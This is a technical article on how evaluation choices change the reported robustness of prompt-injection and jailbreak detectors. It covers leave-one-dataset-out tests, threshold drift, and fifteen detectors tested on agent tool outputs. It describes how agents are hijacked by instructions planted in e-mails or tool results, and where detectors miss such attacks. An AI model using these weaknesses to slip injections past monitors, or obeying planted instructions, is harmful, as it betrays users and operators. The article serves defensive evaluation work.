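# How the Test Protocol Changes the Reported Robustness of Classifiers

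## What a robustness figure measures and what the test fixes

A security classifier is a program that sorts inputs into malicious and benign. Malware scanners do this for files, intrusion detectors for network traffic, and prompt-injection detectors for text sent to a language model, because an attacker may have hidden instructions for the model in that text. Developers usually train a classifier on labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs, then test it on held-out examples. Its robustness is how well it still catches attacks when conditions differ from those in training, especially when someone is trying to evade it. Developers tend to publish robustness as a single number, which buyers and researchers use to compare classifiers.

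A test's protocol is the set of choices the tester makes before measuring robustness: which data to train on and which to hold back, where the attacks come from, what the attacker knows, how many tries the attacker gets, and what counts as a success. Changing the protocol can greatly change the robustness figure even when the classifier stays the same.

### Scores, thresholds and the usual metrics

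A detector is a classifier that flags attacks or malicious inputs. It normally gives each input a score, say between 0 and 1, and flags every input that scores above a threshold the operator picks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign inputs. The table gives counts for an invented detector at two thresholds, tested on 1,000 attacks and 10,000 benign inputs.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
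|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 970 | 880 |
| Attacks passed | 30 | 120 |
| Benign inputs flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Benign inputs passed | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 97% | 88% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attack success rate, single attempts | 3% | 12% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the number of flagged attacks divided by all attacks, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the number of flagged benign inputs divided by all benign inputs. Either rate is easy to improve at the expense of the other, so evaluators often fix one and report the other. "TPR at 1% FPR" is the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of benign inputs, here 97%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that get past the classifier. It equals 100% minus the TPR when counted over single attempts, but it can be very different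 when counted over goals, as the worked example below shows.

Because attacks are rare in most real traffic, even a 1% false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose the invented detector reads a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. At the lower threshold, it flags 97 attacks and about 10,000 harmless inputs, so roughly one alert in a hundred is real. At the higher threshold, about one alert in twelve is real. Experts consulted for *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) put the tolerable false positive rate for antivirus engines at around 1 in 10,000 or lower. A detector with excellent results at a 1% false positive rate can therefore be unusable at the rate its operator can tolerate.

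An evaluator who reads the TPR at 1% FPR off the test results has also used the test data to choose the threshold, which no operator can do in advance. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) calls this an overfit measure and requires developers to set the threshold on training or validation data. Its combined score is the TPR minus a penalty for exceeding the target FPR, equal to the excess FPR divided by the target. With a target of 1% and a test FPR of 1.5%, the penalty is 0.5, so a TPR of 0.97 gives a score of 0.47.

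AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that the classifier scores a random attack above a random benign input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUC averages over all thresholds, a high value can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. If 2% of benign inputs (such as security newsletters that quote attacks) outscore every attack and the other 98% score below every attack, the AUC is 0.98. The TPR at 1% FPR is still zero, because a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of benign inputs sits above all the attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) accordingly recommends computing the AUC only up to a tractable false positive rate, and reporting precision, the share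 of alerts that are real, alongside the share of attacks caught.

### Everything else that enters the figure

With these metrics in hand, a reported robustness figure can be written as the output of a function:

reported robustness = F(classifier, training data, test data, attacker's access and budget, threshold, counting rule)

Access means what the attacker can see. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, from black-box attacks, made with little or no such knowledge. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A black-box attacker may still be able to query the system. Some systems return a confidence score, which lets the attacker see whether a small edit helped, while others return only the final label. The budget is the number of queries or tries the attacker is allowed. NIST reports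 that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a test that stops after ten assumes a weaker attacker than one that stops after a thousand.

The counting rule decides what a success is, and it has more parts than one would expect. An evaluator can count an attack as successful once it passes the detector, or only once the model behind the detector has carried out the attacker's instruction. The denominator can be attempts or goals, where a goal is the thing the attacker wants and an attempt is one input sent to get it. If harm has to be judged from free text, a further classifier or a person does the judging and makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what those mistakes do to a single-attempt ASR. If the true success probability is α, the expected measured rate is

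judge's TPR × α + judge's FPR × (1 − α).

In the paper's numerical example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems' outputs. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy, as a careful paper might, would not reveal this problem.

A typical headline, such as "Detector X reaches an AUC of 0.99", names the classifier but leaves the reader to look elsewhere for the other details of the test. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. They found that papers frequently define attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and often leave its computation out of the released code. They also criticize a published comparison that sampled 392 responses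 per goal for one attack method and only one for the other. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) objects to reporting an attack at a few parameter settings when it has many and its success varies substantially across them. Both papers concern attacks on language models themselves, but a detector's miss rate is incomplete in the same ways when the evaluator does not state the attack settings and the number of tries.

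Chouldechova and colleagues say that two such rates should be compared only if the quantities being estimated are comparable and each test measures the quantity it claims to. A larger sample would not fix a failure of the first condition, which they liken to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

### The split, the sample and the target of the attack

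Three of these choices recur in published cases where somebody varied the protocol and measured the change.

The test protocol fixes, among other things, how the evaluator divides the corpus. A random split draws training and test items at random from the same pool, so a test item's close relatives may well be in the training data. A group split keeps related items (copies, paraphrases, answers to one question) on the same side. Stricter splits hold out a later period, a family of attacks or, in leave-one-dataset-out testing, one whole dataset at a time. All of these tests are legitimate, but they measure different things. A random split estimates performance on new items like those in the corpus, so it is the right estimate only if the classifier will meet similar items in deployment.

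No intended use justifies a sampling fault, which is a flaw in how test items were drawn or built that makes the figure wrong even for the question the test was meant to answer. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 attacks in a test set are near copies of training items. A detector that catches all the copies and 80% of the rest scores 86%, and the six extra points come from memorization. Irrelevant differences between the classes can also inflate the figure. If the attacks in a corpus are mostly long and the benign inputs mostly short, a detector can score well by measuring length. A feature like length, which predicts the label in the test data but has nothing to do with whether an input is an attack, is called a shortcut.

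A robustness figure also depends on which system the attacks were optimised against. In a transfer test, the evaluator uses a fixed set of attacks made without access to the classifier under test, usually by optimising them on a stand-in model called the surrogate. The resulting figure is at best an upper bound on robustness to a better-informed attacker, who could send the same attacks and then look for better ones. A re-optimised attack, often called adaptive, comes from a fresh search against the system under test, using its responses or internals. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends attacks optimised for the system under evaluation because real attackers can probe a new system's particular weaknesses. In use, an input passes through preprocessing, the classifier, a threshold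 and perhaps a further filter or model. An attack optimised against the classifier alone may fail against this deployed pipeline, or it may get through because of a step that the laboratory test left out.

Any one of these choices can be wrong even when the others are right. For example, a test set can have no duplicates and be split by dataset, but still contain only attacks written two years earlier for a different model.

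### One detector, 3% and 78%

The following example is invented. Take the detector from the table at its lower threshold, where it misses 3% of single attempts. Now let the attacker have 50 tries at each goal, and count a goal as lost if any one of them gets through. If the tries are independent and each has the same 3% chance, all 50 fail with probability 0.97^50, which is about 0.22. The attacker reaches

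1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 0.78,

or about 78% of goals. One evaluator reports an ASR of 3% and another reports 78%, both correctly, for the same detector with the same weights and the same threshold.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, where a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. They warn that this calculation may not describe attackers who adapt or requests of unequal difficulty. Real tries depart from the formula in several ways, most of which lower the result.

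Goals differ in difficulty. If half the goals have a 6% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is still 3%, but fifty tries reach only about 48% of goals. If instead 3% of goals succeed every time and the rest never do, fifty tries reach 3%, the same as one try. For a given average, differences in difficulty can only lower the result, because the easy goals are reached early and the remaining tries go to hard ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) work this out in general in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For any single goal with a non-zero chance, the probability that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over a set that contains enough very hard goals, that probability shrinks only as a power of the number of tries, which is much slower. A small measurement from CAISI fits this pattern. Across five tasks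 that involved hijacking an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance on each independent try, the rate after 25 tries would have been practically 100%.

The outcomes of repeated attempts at the same goal are also correlated. A detector with fixed weights and no randomness gives the same text the same score every time, so resending it gains nothing, and light paraphrases of a flagged text are often flagged too. An operator who locks an account after five alerts further reduces the number of attempts.

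Feedback has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees scores can keep the edits that lower them, so the fortieth try has a far better chance than the first, and the true figure may exceed 78%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that picking the best of many responses also amplifies the judge's false positives, which can inflate the measured figure. If a judge wrongly scores 1% of failed attempts as successes, 50 failed attempts will produce at least one false success about 39% of the time.

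The figure for fifty tries could therefore be higher or lower than 78%. To measure it, an evaluator has to run fifty tries, with goals like a real attacker's and the feedback that attacker would get.

### Unfamiliar data and an opponent who searches

"Robustness" covers two properties that the protocols above measure separately. Under distribution shift, the inputs in use come from a different source than the training data: new software, another company's e-mail, a different style of attack. Nobody chose those inputs because the classifier gets them wrong. An adversary does choose them for that reason. In symbols, with f the classifier, shift asks for

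the average of error(f, x) over inputs x from a new distribution Q,

while an adversarial test asks for

the average, over inputs x, of the largest error(f, x′) among the variants x′ that the attacker may make of x.

Adversarial tests differ from tests on unfamiliar data in the order of moves. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the adversarial setting as a game in which the learner picks the model first and the adversary then picks the test point, within a budget. The paper also studies an intermediate case, in which the adversary shifts the whole test distribution by a bounded amount. After retraining a detector, a developer can reuse a held-out dataset from an unfamiliar source, provided it stayed out of the training data. Attacks optimised against the old version are not an adequate substitute for a new search against the retrained one.

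Random sampling also tends to miss rare failures that a search can find. Suppose one in a million variants of an attack evades a detector. A test on 10,000 random variants will find no misses about 99% of the time. An attacker who can see the detector's scores and adjust the attack to lower them may need far fewer than 10,000 queries to find a variant that evades it, and can then reuse that variant.

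*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that performance against the worst change in an allowed set is a lower bound on performance against every change in that set. Natural shifts often fall outside the set, so an adversarial test does not make a test on natural shifts redundant. For image classifiers, the set was at least definite, such as all changes that alter each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that attacks on language models have no comparable bound, since any text may be a valid attack. Without a definite set, the true worst case cannot be computed, and a test can report only the worst case its search found within its budget.

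Adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift do not always improve together. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) describes a case where a spurious feature, one correlated with the label only by coincidence, raises adversarial robustness. Such a feature can reduce accuracy on data from other sources, where the correlation may not hold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a paper on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, treats shift and adaptive attack as separate axes for the same reason and recommends testing on both before deployment.

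## Prompt-attack classifiers tested on datasets they never saw

Developers usually train a detector on a pool of several public collections whose malicious prompts differ in length, format and style. A random split of the pool puts prompts from every collection in both the training and test sets. Fomin measured how far scores fall when the evaluator keeps one whole collection out of training and tests on it.

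### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password from a model's instructions, and prompt injections, many of which are hidden in an e-mail or tool output that the model reads. The benign prompts come from sources such as the Enron e-mail corpus and Dolly, a set of everyday instructions used to train chatbots.

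The detectors are linear probes. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Fomin takes the list at the end of the user's message, which has 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, and fits a logistic regression to it. The regression multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious. The language model stays unchanged, so a new probe takes only minutes to train.

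In leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), the evaluator sets one dataset aside, trains a classifier on all the others, and scores the prompts in the missing dataset. The evaluator then puts that dataset back and repeats the procedure with the next. If D is the whole collection and D_i the dataset set aside in round i,

LODO_i = Metric(classifier trained on D without D_i, tested on D_i).

Fomin merged two datasets built around the same password game, leaving 17 datasets with one test round for each. Six contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so most cannot have an individual AUC. Fomin therefore pools the scores from all rounds into one AUC and reports accuracy separately for each dataset. He compares these results with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which randomly splits the pooled prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

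| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.9 |

Each difference in the table is one published AUC minus the other. Fomin prints the last difference as 16.5, which does not match the AUCs. The Llama probe ranks a random attack below a random benign prompt 0.4% of the time under cross-validation and 8.8% of the time under LODO. This decline does not appear on the official test sets that come with some of the datasets, where the same probe scores 0.997.

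The pooled LODO AUC is hard to interpret because it combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, its benign prompts can outrank the other's attacks, even when each classifier ranks its own held-out dataset perfectly. Some of the lost AUC may therefore reflect differences in scale between classifiers. But ranking also gets worse within some datasets. Across the six datasets that contain both classes, the AUC under LODO ranges from 0.655 to 0.994. Both problems affect an operator who applies one threshold to all traffic.

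Six datasets have an official test set, which allows a comparison dataset by dataset for the Llama probe.

| Dataset | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy under LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (half attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap (all attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire (40% attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron (all benign) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
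| deepset (37% attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard (30% attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

On Enron, the gap comes entirely from false alarms, which rise from 0.8% to 17.4% of e-mails. On Mosscap, it comes from missed attacks, which rise from 0.5% to 20.6%. The two accuracy columns use different prompts from the same source, so small gaps deserve little weight. The 2.5-point gap on deepset, for example, amounts to about three of its 116 test prompts.

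A dataset's LODO result also depends on which language model the probe is built on. With InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in tool responses, held out of training, the Llama probe catches 98.9% of the injections and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe catches none.

### Recognising the source instead of the attack

In 11 of the 17 datasets, every prompt has the same label, so a classifier can get the label right by recognizing the source of a prompt, without detecting an attack. For example, it can label text formatted like an Enron e-mail as benign and text formatted like the Mosscap password game as malicious. This shortcut raises cross-validation scores because the training data usually contains hundreds or thousands of prompts from the same dataset as the test prompt. Under LODO the shortcut no longer helps, and it may do harm. A probe that has learned to associate e-mail formatting with benign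 text could mislabel the prompts in LLMail, a dataset of injections written as e-mails.

The activations contain enough information to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a second classifier to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero and each entry ideally stands for one concept. With the raw activations, which the probes in the tables above use, the dataset classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

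To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's coefficient in the full classifier, w_j, with its coefficient after dataset i is removed from training, w_j^(−i). The retention of feature j is the smallest ratio across all removals:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A feature whose coefficient falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when one dataset is removed has a retention of at most 0.25, however stable it is otherwise. A negative retention means the coefficient changed sign. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 had a retention below 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, and on Llama it is 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

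Of the 14 Llama features, eight were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones, so they were useful because they identified sources. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts and looked like real signs of attack, but one of them kept only 3% of its coefficient when the jayavibhav dataset was absent. A developer who checked only how often each feature was active on attacks would have kept all six, including that one.

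Deleting these 14 features did not improve the LODO figure, as it should have if they caused the gap. The mean AUC over the datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin explains that other features compensate, and so does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Information about the source may be spread over so many features that deleting 14 changes little, or much of the gap may come from something else, such as kinds of attack that are missing from the remaining training data. The gap also appears in datasets with both classes. It averages 12.5 points of accuracy over five of them, excluding BIPIA, a set of injections in documents that is 95% malicious.

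A broader intervention removed the 16 directions in activation space that best predict the dataset. This lowered LODO accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 on average. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The dataset-predicting directions evidently carry information about attacks as well as sources. They also account for 9.2% of the norm of the attack classifier's weights, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Fomin takes this as evidence that the two kinds of information overlap, but not as proof of a causal link.

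That experiment was one of seven attempted remedies, most of them standard methods for making classifiers transfer between sources.

| Remedy | Change under LODO, points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset-predicting directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
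| Balancing attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the variant |
| Zeroing the 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The changes appear to be measured in overall accuracy, so they cannot be compared directly with the 8.4-point gap in AUC. None is large on either scale. Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive, and leaves open whether better settings exist for the adversarial method in the first row, whose results varied between runs. These methods generally assume that a classifier can discard information about the source while keeping information about the attack. The overlap suggests that this is hard here.

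### New content, new attacks, or both

A dataset that the classifier has never seen differs from the training data in several ways at once, including the attacks, the surrounding text and the format. LODO does not show which difference lowered performance. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of two of these differences on a narrower task, detecting prompts that try to make a model disclose confidential text, which may be the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or documents the model has retrieved.

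In the system-prompt experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired 212 confidential texts with either an ordinary question or an attack built from one of 83 templates. They held out 30% of the texts and 30% of the templates and trained on pairs drawn from the rest. They then ran four tests: familiar texts with familiar attacks, new texts with familiar attacks, familiar texts with new attacks, and new texts with new attacks.

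Their detectors use the probabilities that the language model assigns to a short run of tokens, which a small network turns into a risk score. One version, Behavior, appends a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" and measures the probability the model assigns to it. Another, Exact, appends the opening tokens of the confidential text instead. End20 appends nothing and uses the last 20 tokens of the input. The table shows the published AUCs for system-prompt leakage, averaged over eleven language models.

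| Detector | Both familiar | New texts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End20 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Behavior | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

New confidential texts barely change End20's score, while new attacks lower it by about 21 points. On Llama-4-Scout, its AUC was 0.986 with new texts and 0.557, close to chance, with new attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that End20 relies on surface patterns in the input. An evaluator who held out only the texts could fairly have called the test data "unseen" but would have missed this weakness. Behavior's score barely changes under any of the splits, so a stricter protocol does not lower every detector's figure. End20 beats Behavior on four of the eleven models when both the texts and the attacks are familiar, but loses to it on all eleven when the attacks are new.

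The reserved templates were drawn at random, so some may closely resemble templates used in training. Holding out a whole type of attack is a harder test. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on attacks that ask for the confidential text word for word and tested on attacks that seek its meaning, for instance through a translation, Behavior averaged 0.939 with new texts and new attacks. Training on the second type raised the average to 0.995. The test was easier on the benign side because all the ordinary questions in the system-prompt experiment came from one set of search queries, Natural Questions. A detector could raise false alarms on other kinds of harmless text without lowering its score under any of these splits.

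Fomin also held out whole categories of attack, and the pooled AUC fell another 2.8 points below its LODO level. Direct harmful requests accounted for most of the extra loss in accuracy on attacks. Accuracy on these requests dropped from 71.1% to 44.6% when both datasets of that kind, AdvBench and HarmBench, were left out of training. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, accuracy fell by a point or less. Results for LLMail improved by 9.9 points without the other two indirect-injection datasets, so more training data from the same nominal category does not always help.

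### Scores and thresholds after the attacks change

An operator has to choose a threshold on familiar data and then keep it on new data. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released injection detectors (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2) under that condition. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in the deepset collection and kept it fixed on every other dataset. In the table, "hijack" instructions change what the model does, for example by making it answer in emoji, but contain no harmful text.

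| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: injections in deepset | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Missed: jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Missed: harmful instructions in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Missed: hijack instructions in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Benign documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |

Biswas also measured how confidently the detectors pass the attacks they miss. His severity score is the average of 1 − p over missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every combination with at least ten misses. Much of this is due to the low thresholds, which run from 0.004 to 0.028. A missed attack has a p below the threshold by definition, so no detector's severity could have been below 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the average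 p for missed attacks was only 0.001 to 0.007, clearly below the thresholds in most cases. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not catch these attacks, because the detectors give them probabilities close to zero.

Expected calibration error, the usual check on such scores, can miss the problem. It sorts inputs into bins by score, compares each bin's average score with the share of its inputs that are attacks, and averages the differences. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on harmful instructions in documents, the error was 0.062 over all inputs and 0.907 over the attacks alone. The overall error looks small mainly because attacks are rare. The test had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so attacks made up about 7% of the inputs, and 7% of 0.907 is roughly 0.06.

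The attack-only version is also flawed, because it measures how low the scores on attacks are, whatever the cause, and reveals little about whether the detector ranks attacks above benign inputs. A detector that gave every input in that test a score of 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an attack-only error of 0.93. Prompt-Guard-2's scores in this test were poor as probabilities but still useful for ranking. It had an AUC of 0.894 and caught 78% of the attacks at its threshold of 0.004.

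How much a new threshold helps depends on how well the detector ranks attacks above benign documents. On hijack instructions, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.424, worse than chance. Resetting its threshold to flag 1% of the benign documents raised the share of missed attacks from 69.3% to 99.3%. Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by asking it whether the input contained an injection. It missed 80.5% of hijack instructions at its fixed threshold, but its AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of benign documents. An operator could lower that threshold to catch some of the attacks it missed without exceeding the original false-alarm limit.

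A change in benign traffic can also invalidate a threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) set a linear probe's threshold to give 5% false positives on Dolly prompts. At that threshold, the probe flagged 12% to 20% of real users' prompts, depending on which of four language models supplied the activations. Choosing the threshold on real users' prompts corrected the false-positive rate but lowered average detection over twelve families of jailbreaks, from 95.4% to 70.5% with Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% with Vicuna. The attacks were published prompts that nobody had optimised against the detectors. LODO as Fomin applies it tests a classifier on unfamiliar benign sources, but an operator can't work out from a pooled AUC how many false alarms to expect from them.

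### Whether omitting a whole dataset is too harsh

Developers can object that LODO always tests a version of the classifier that lacks the most relevant data, whereas they will train the deployed version on all the data they have. If the omitted dataset has a format that never occurs in real traffic, a low score on it is weak evidence about deployment. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's preprint about its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report that the detector scored far below its LODO average on one benchmark, ilion-bench, which they attribute to the benchmark's unusual role-playing structure. However, the detector also did badly on ilion-bench under ordinary cross-validation, with prompts from the benchmark in its training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was 74.6% at the main threshold, compared with an average of 95.7% across datasets. Omission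 therefore cannot explain the whole shortfall. The fair measure of its effect is the difference between the scores under the two protocols on the same dataset.

Datasets differ in what they label as malicious, and a classifier can learn a dataset's convention only by training on it. Biswas found that many of the attacks in BIPIA are harmless task instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, and dropped those categories because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. The Llama probe's accuracy on BIPIA is 63.1% when BIPIA is left out of its training data. Some of its errors may reflect disagreement over what counts as an attack, but an operator whose agent should not obey any instruction found in a document would still count them as misses.

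LODO can also understate the loss in deployment. Fomin warns that this happens when the datasets share a methodology, and the collapse on harmful requests when both AdvBench and HarmBench were missing is consistent with that warning. An audit also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them benign, so the good results on some benign sources may be slightly inflated. When a collection is unrepresentative of real traffic, LODO can either overstate or understate the loss. Fomin advises choosing datasets that cover distinct kinds of attack and distinct formats, and running the dataset classifier as a check.

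A company that trains a detector on labelled samples of its own traffic can reasonably test it on later samples of that traffic. LODO imitates the situation of a vendor whose detector will run on unknown customers' e-mails and tools, and for that vendor the spread of results matters as much as the average. The Llama probe's accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly, and its cross-validated AUC of 0.996 does not indicate where in that range accuracy for a new customer would fall.

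LODO does not test a classifier against an adaptive attacker, as Fomin states, so a small gap is not evidence that the classifier would resist one. The method also requires one training run per dataset, which takes little compute for a linear probe but could take too much for a large fine-tuned model. Outsiders can apply LODO to a released detector only if they can retrain the detector without the held-out dataset. They can still look for overlap between the detector's training data and the test set, which *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures directly.

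## Fifteen released injection detectors tested on the text that agents read

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an e-mail search or a bank's payment function, and reading what they return. Anyone who can write text that these tools return can plant instructions in it, for example by sending the user an e-mail or reviewing a hotel. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The user's request is harmless, so a detector that reads only prompts misses the attack. Operators therefore place the detector between the tools and the language model, where it scores every tool output and blocks the ones it flags.

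Tool outputs are mostly records, lists and confirmations, which don't look much like the prompts and documents in many public benchmarks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu tested whether benchmark scores carry over to tool outputs. Liu took fifteen detectors as released and changed only the test text, whereas LODO retrains a classifier without one dataset. The fifteen detectors date from 2023 to 2026 and have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

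### Tool outputs that are benign by construction

The tool outputs come from two benchmarks that test whole agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, and provides 97 user tasks, each with a ground-truth list of the tool calls that solve it. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded each output as an agent would receive it. The data contained no planted injections, so all 339 outputs are benign and nobody had to label them by hand.

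Liu created attacks by putting one of AgentDojo's attack texts into every injection point in a task's data and repeating the calls from the clean run. An output counts as injected if it differs from the clean run's output for the same call, and as benign if it is identical.

Liu first tried a simpler method, searching each output for the attack text. For one of the three attack templates, this labelled every injected output benign. AgentDojo prints its outputs in YAML, a plain-text data format that breaks long text into new lines, so the attack no longer matched the original string. Each template accounts for 144 injected outputs. Adding 144 mislabelled attacks to the 585 benign outputs would give a perfect detector a false positive rate of 144/729, or about 20%.

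The second agent benchmark, tau-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline and prints its outputs in JSON, another data format. It has no injection points, so Liu added 62 attack texts from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. For comparison, Liu used a conventional benchmark, BIPIA, from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). BIPIA inserts attacks into e-mails, tables and programming answers, and splits the attack texts into training and test halves.

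| Test set | Benign | Injected |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no attacks | 339 | none |
| AgentDojo, three attack templates | 585 | 432 |
| AgentDojo, five other templates | 975 | 720 |
| tau-bench | 1,533 | 584 |
| BIPIA, test-half attacks | 1,200 | 2,435 |
| READMEs, business e-mails and web pages | 7,504 | none |

The outputs in the AgentDojo sets are not all independent, because every template uses the same 339 calls. Judging from the counts, each template changes 144 outputs and leaves 195 unchanged, so the 585 benign outputs are the same 195 counted three times. A threshold that flags 1% of them therefore depends on the one or two distinct outputs with the highest scores.

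### Detection at a 1% false positive rate

The table shows the share of injections each detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of the benign items in the same test set. The AgentDojo column uses the three-template set.

| Detector | AgentDojo | tau-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
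| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant-L | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
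| ProtectAI v1 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its AUC on AgentDojo is 0.83, and at its default threshold of 0.5 it flags 73.1% of the injected outputs, but it also flags 20.0% of the benign ones. The published rates imply that it flags about 42% of the outputs with injection points (61 of 144) even when those outputs contain no injection, so many of its apparent detections have little to do with the attack. With the threshold raised so that it flags only 1% of benign outputs, PIGuard detects almost no injections.

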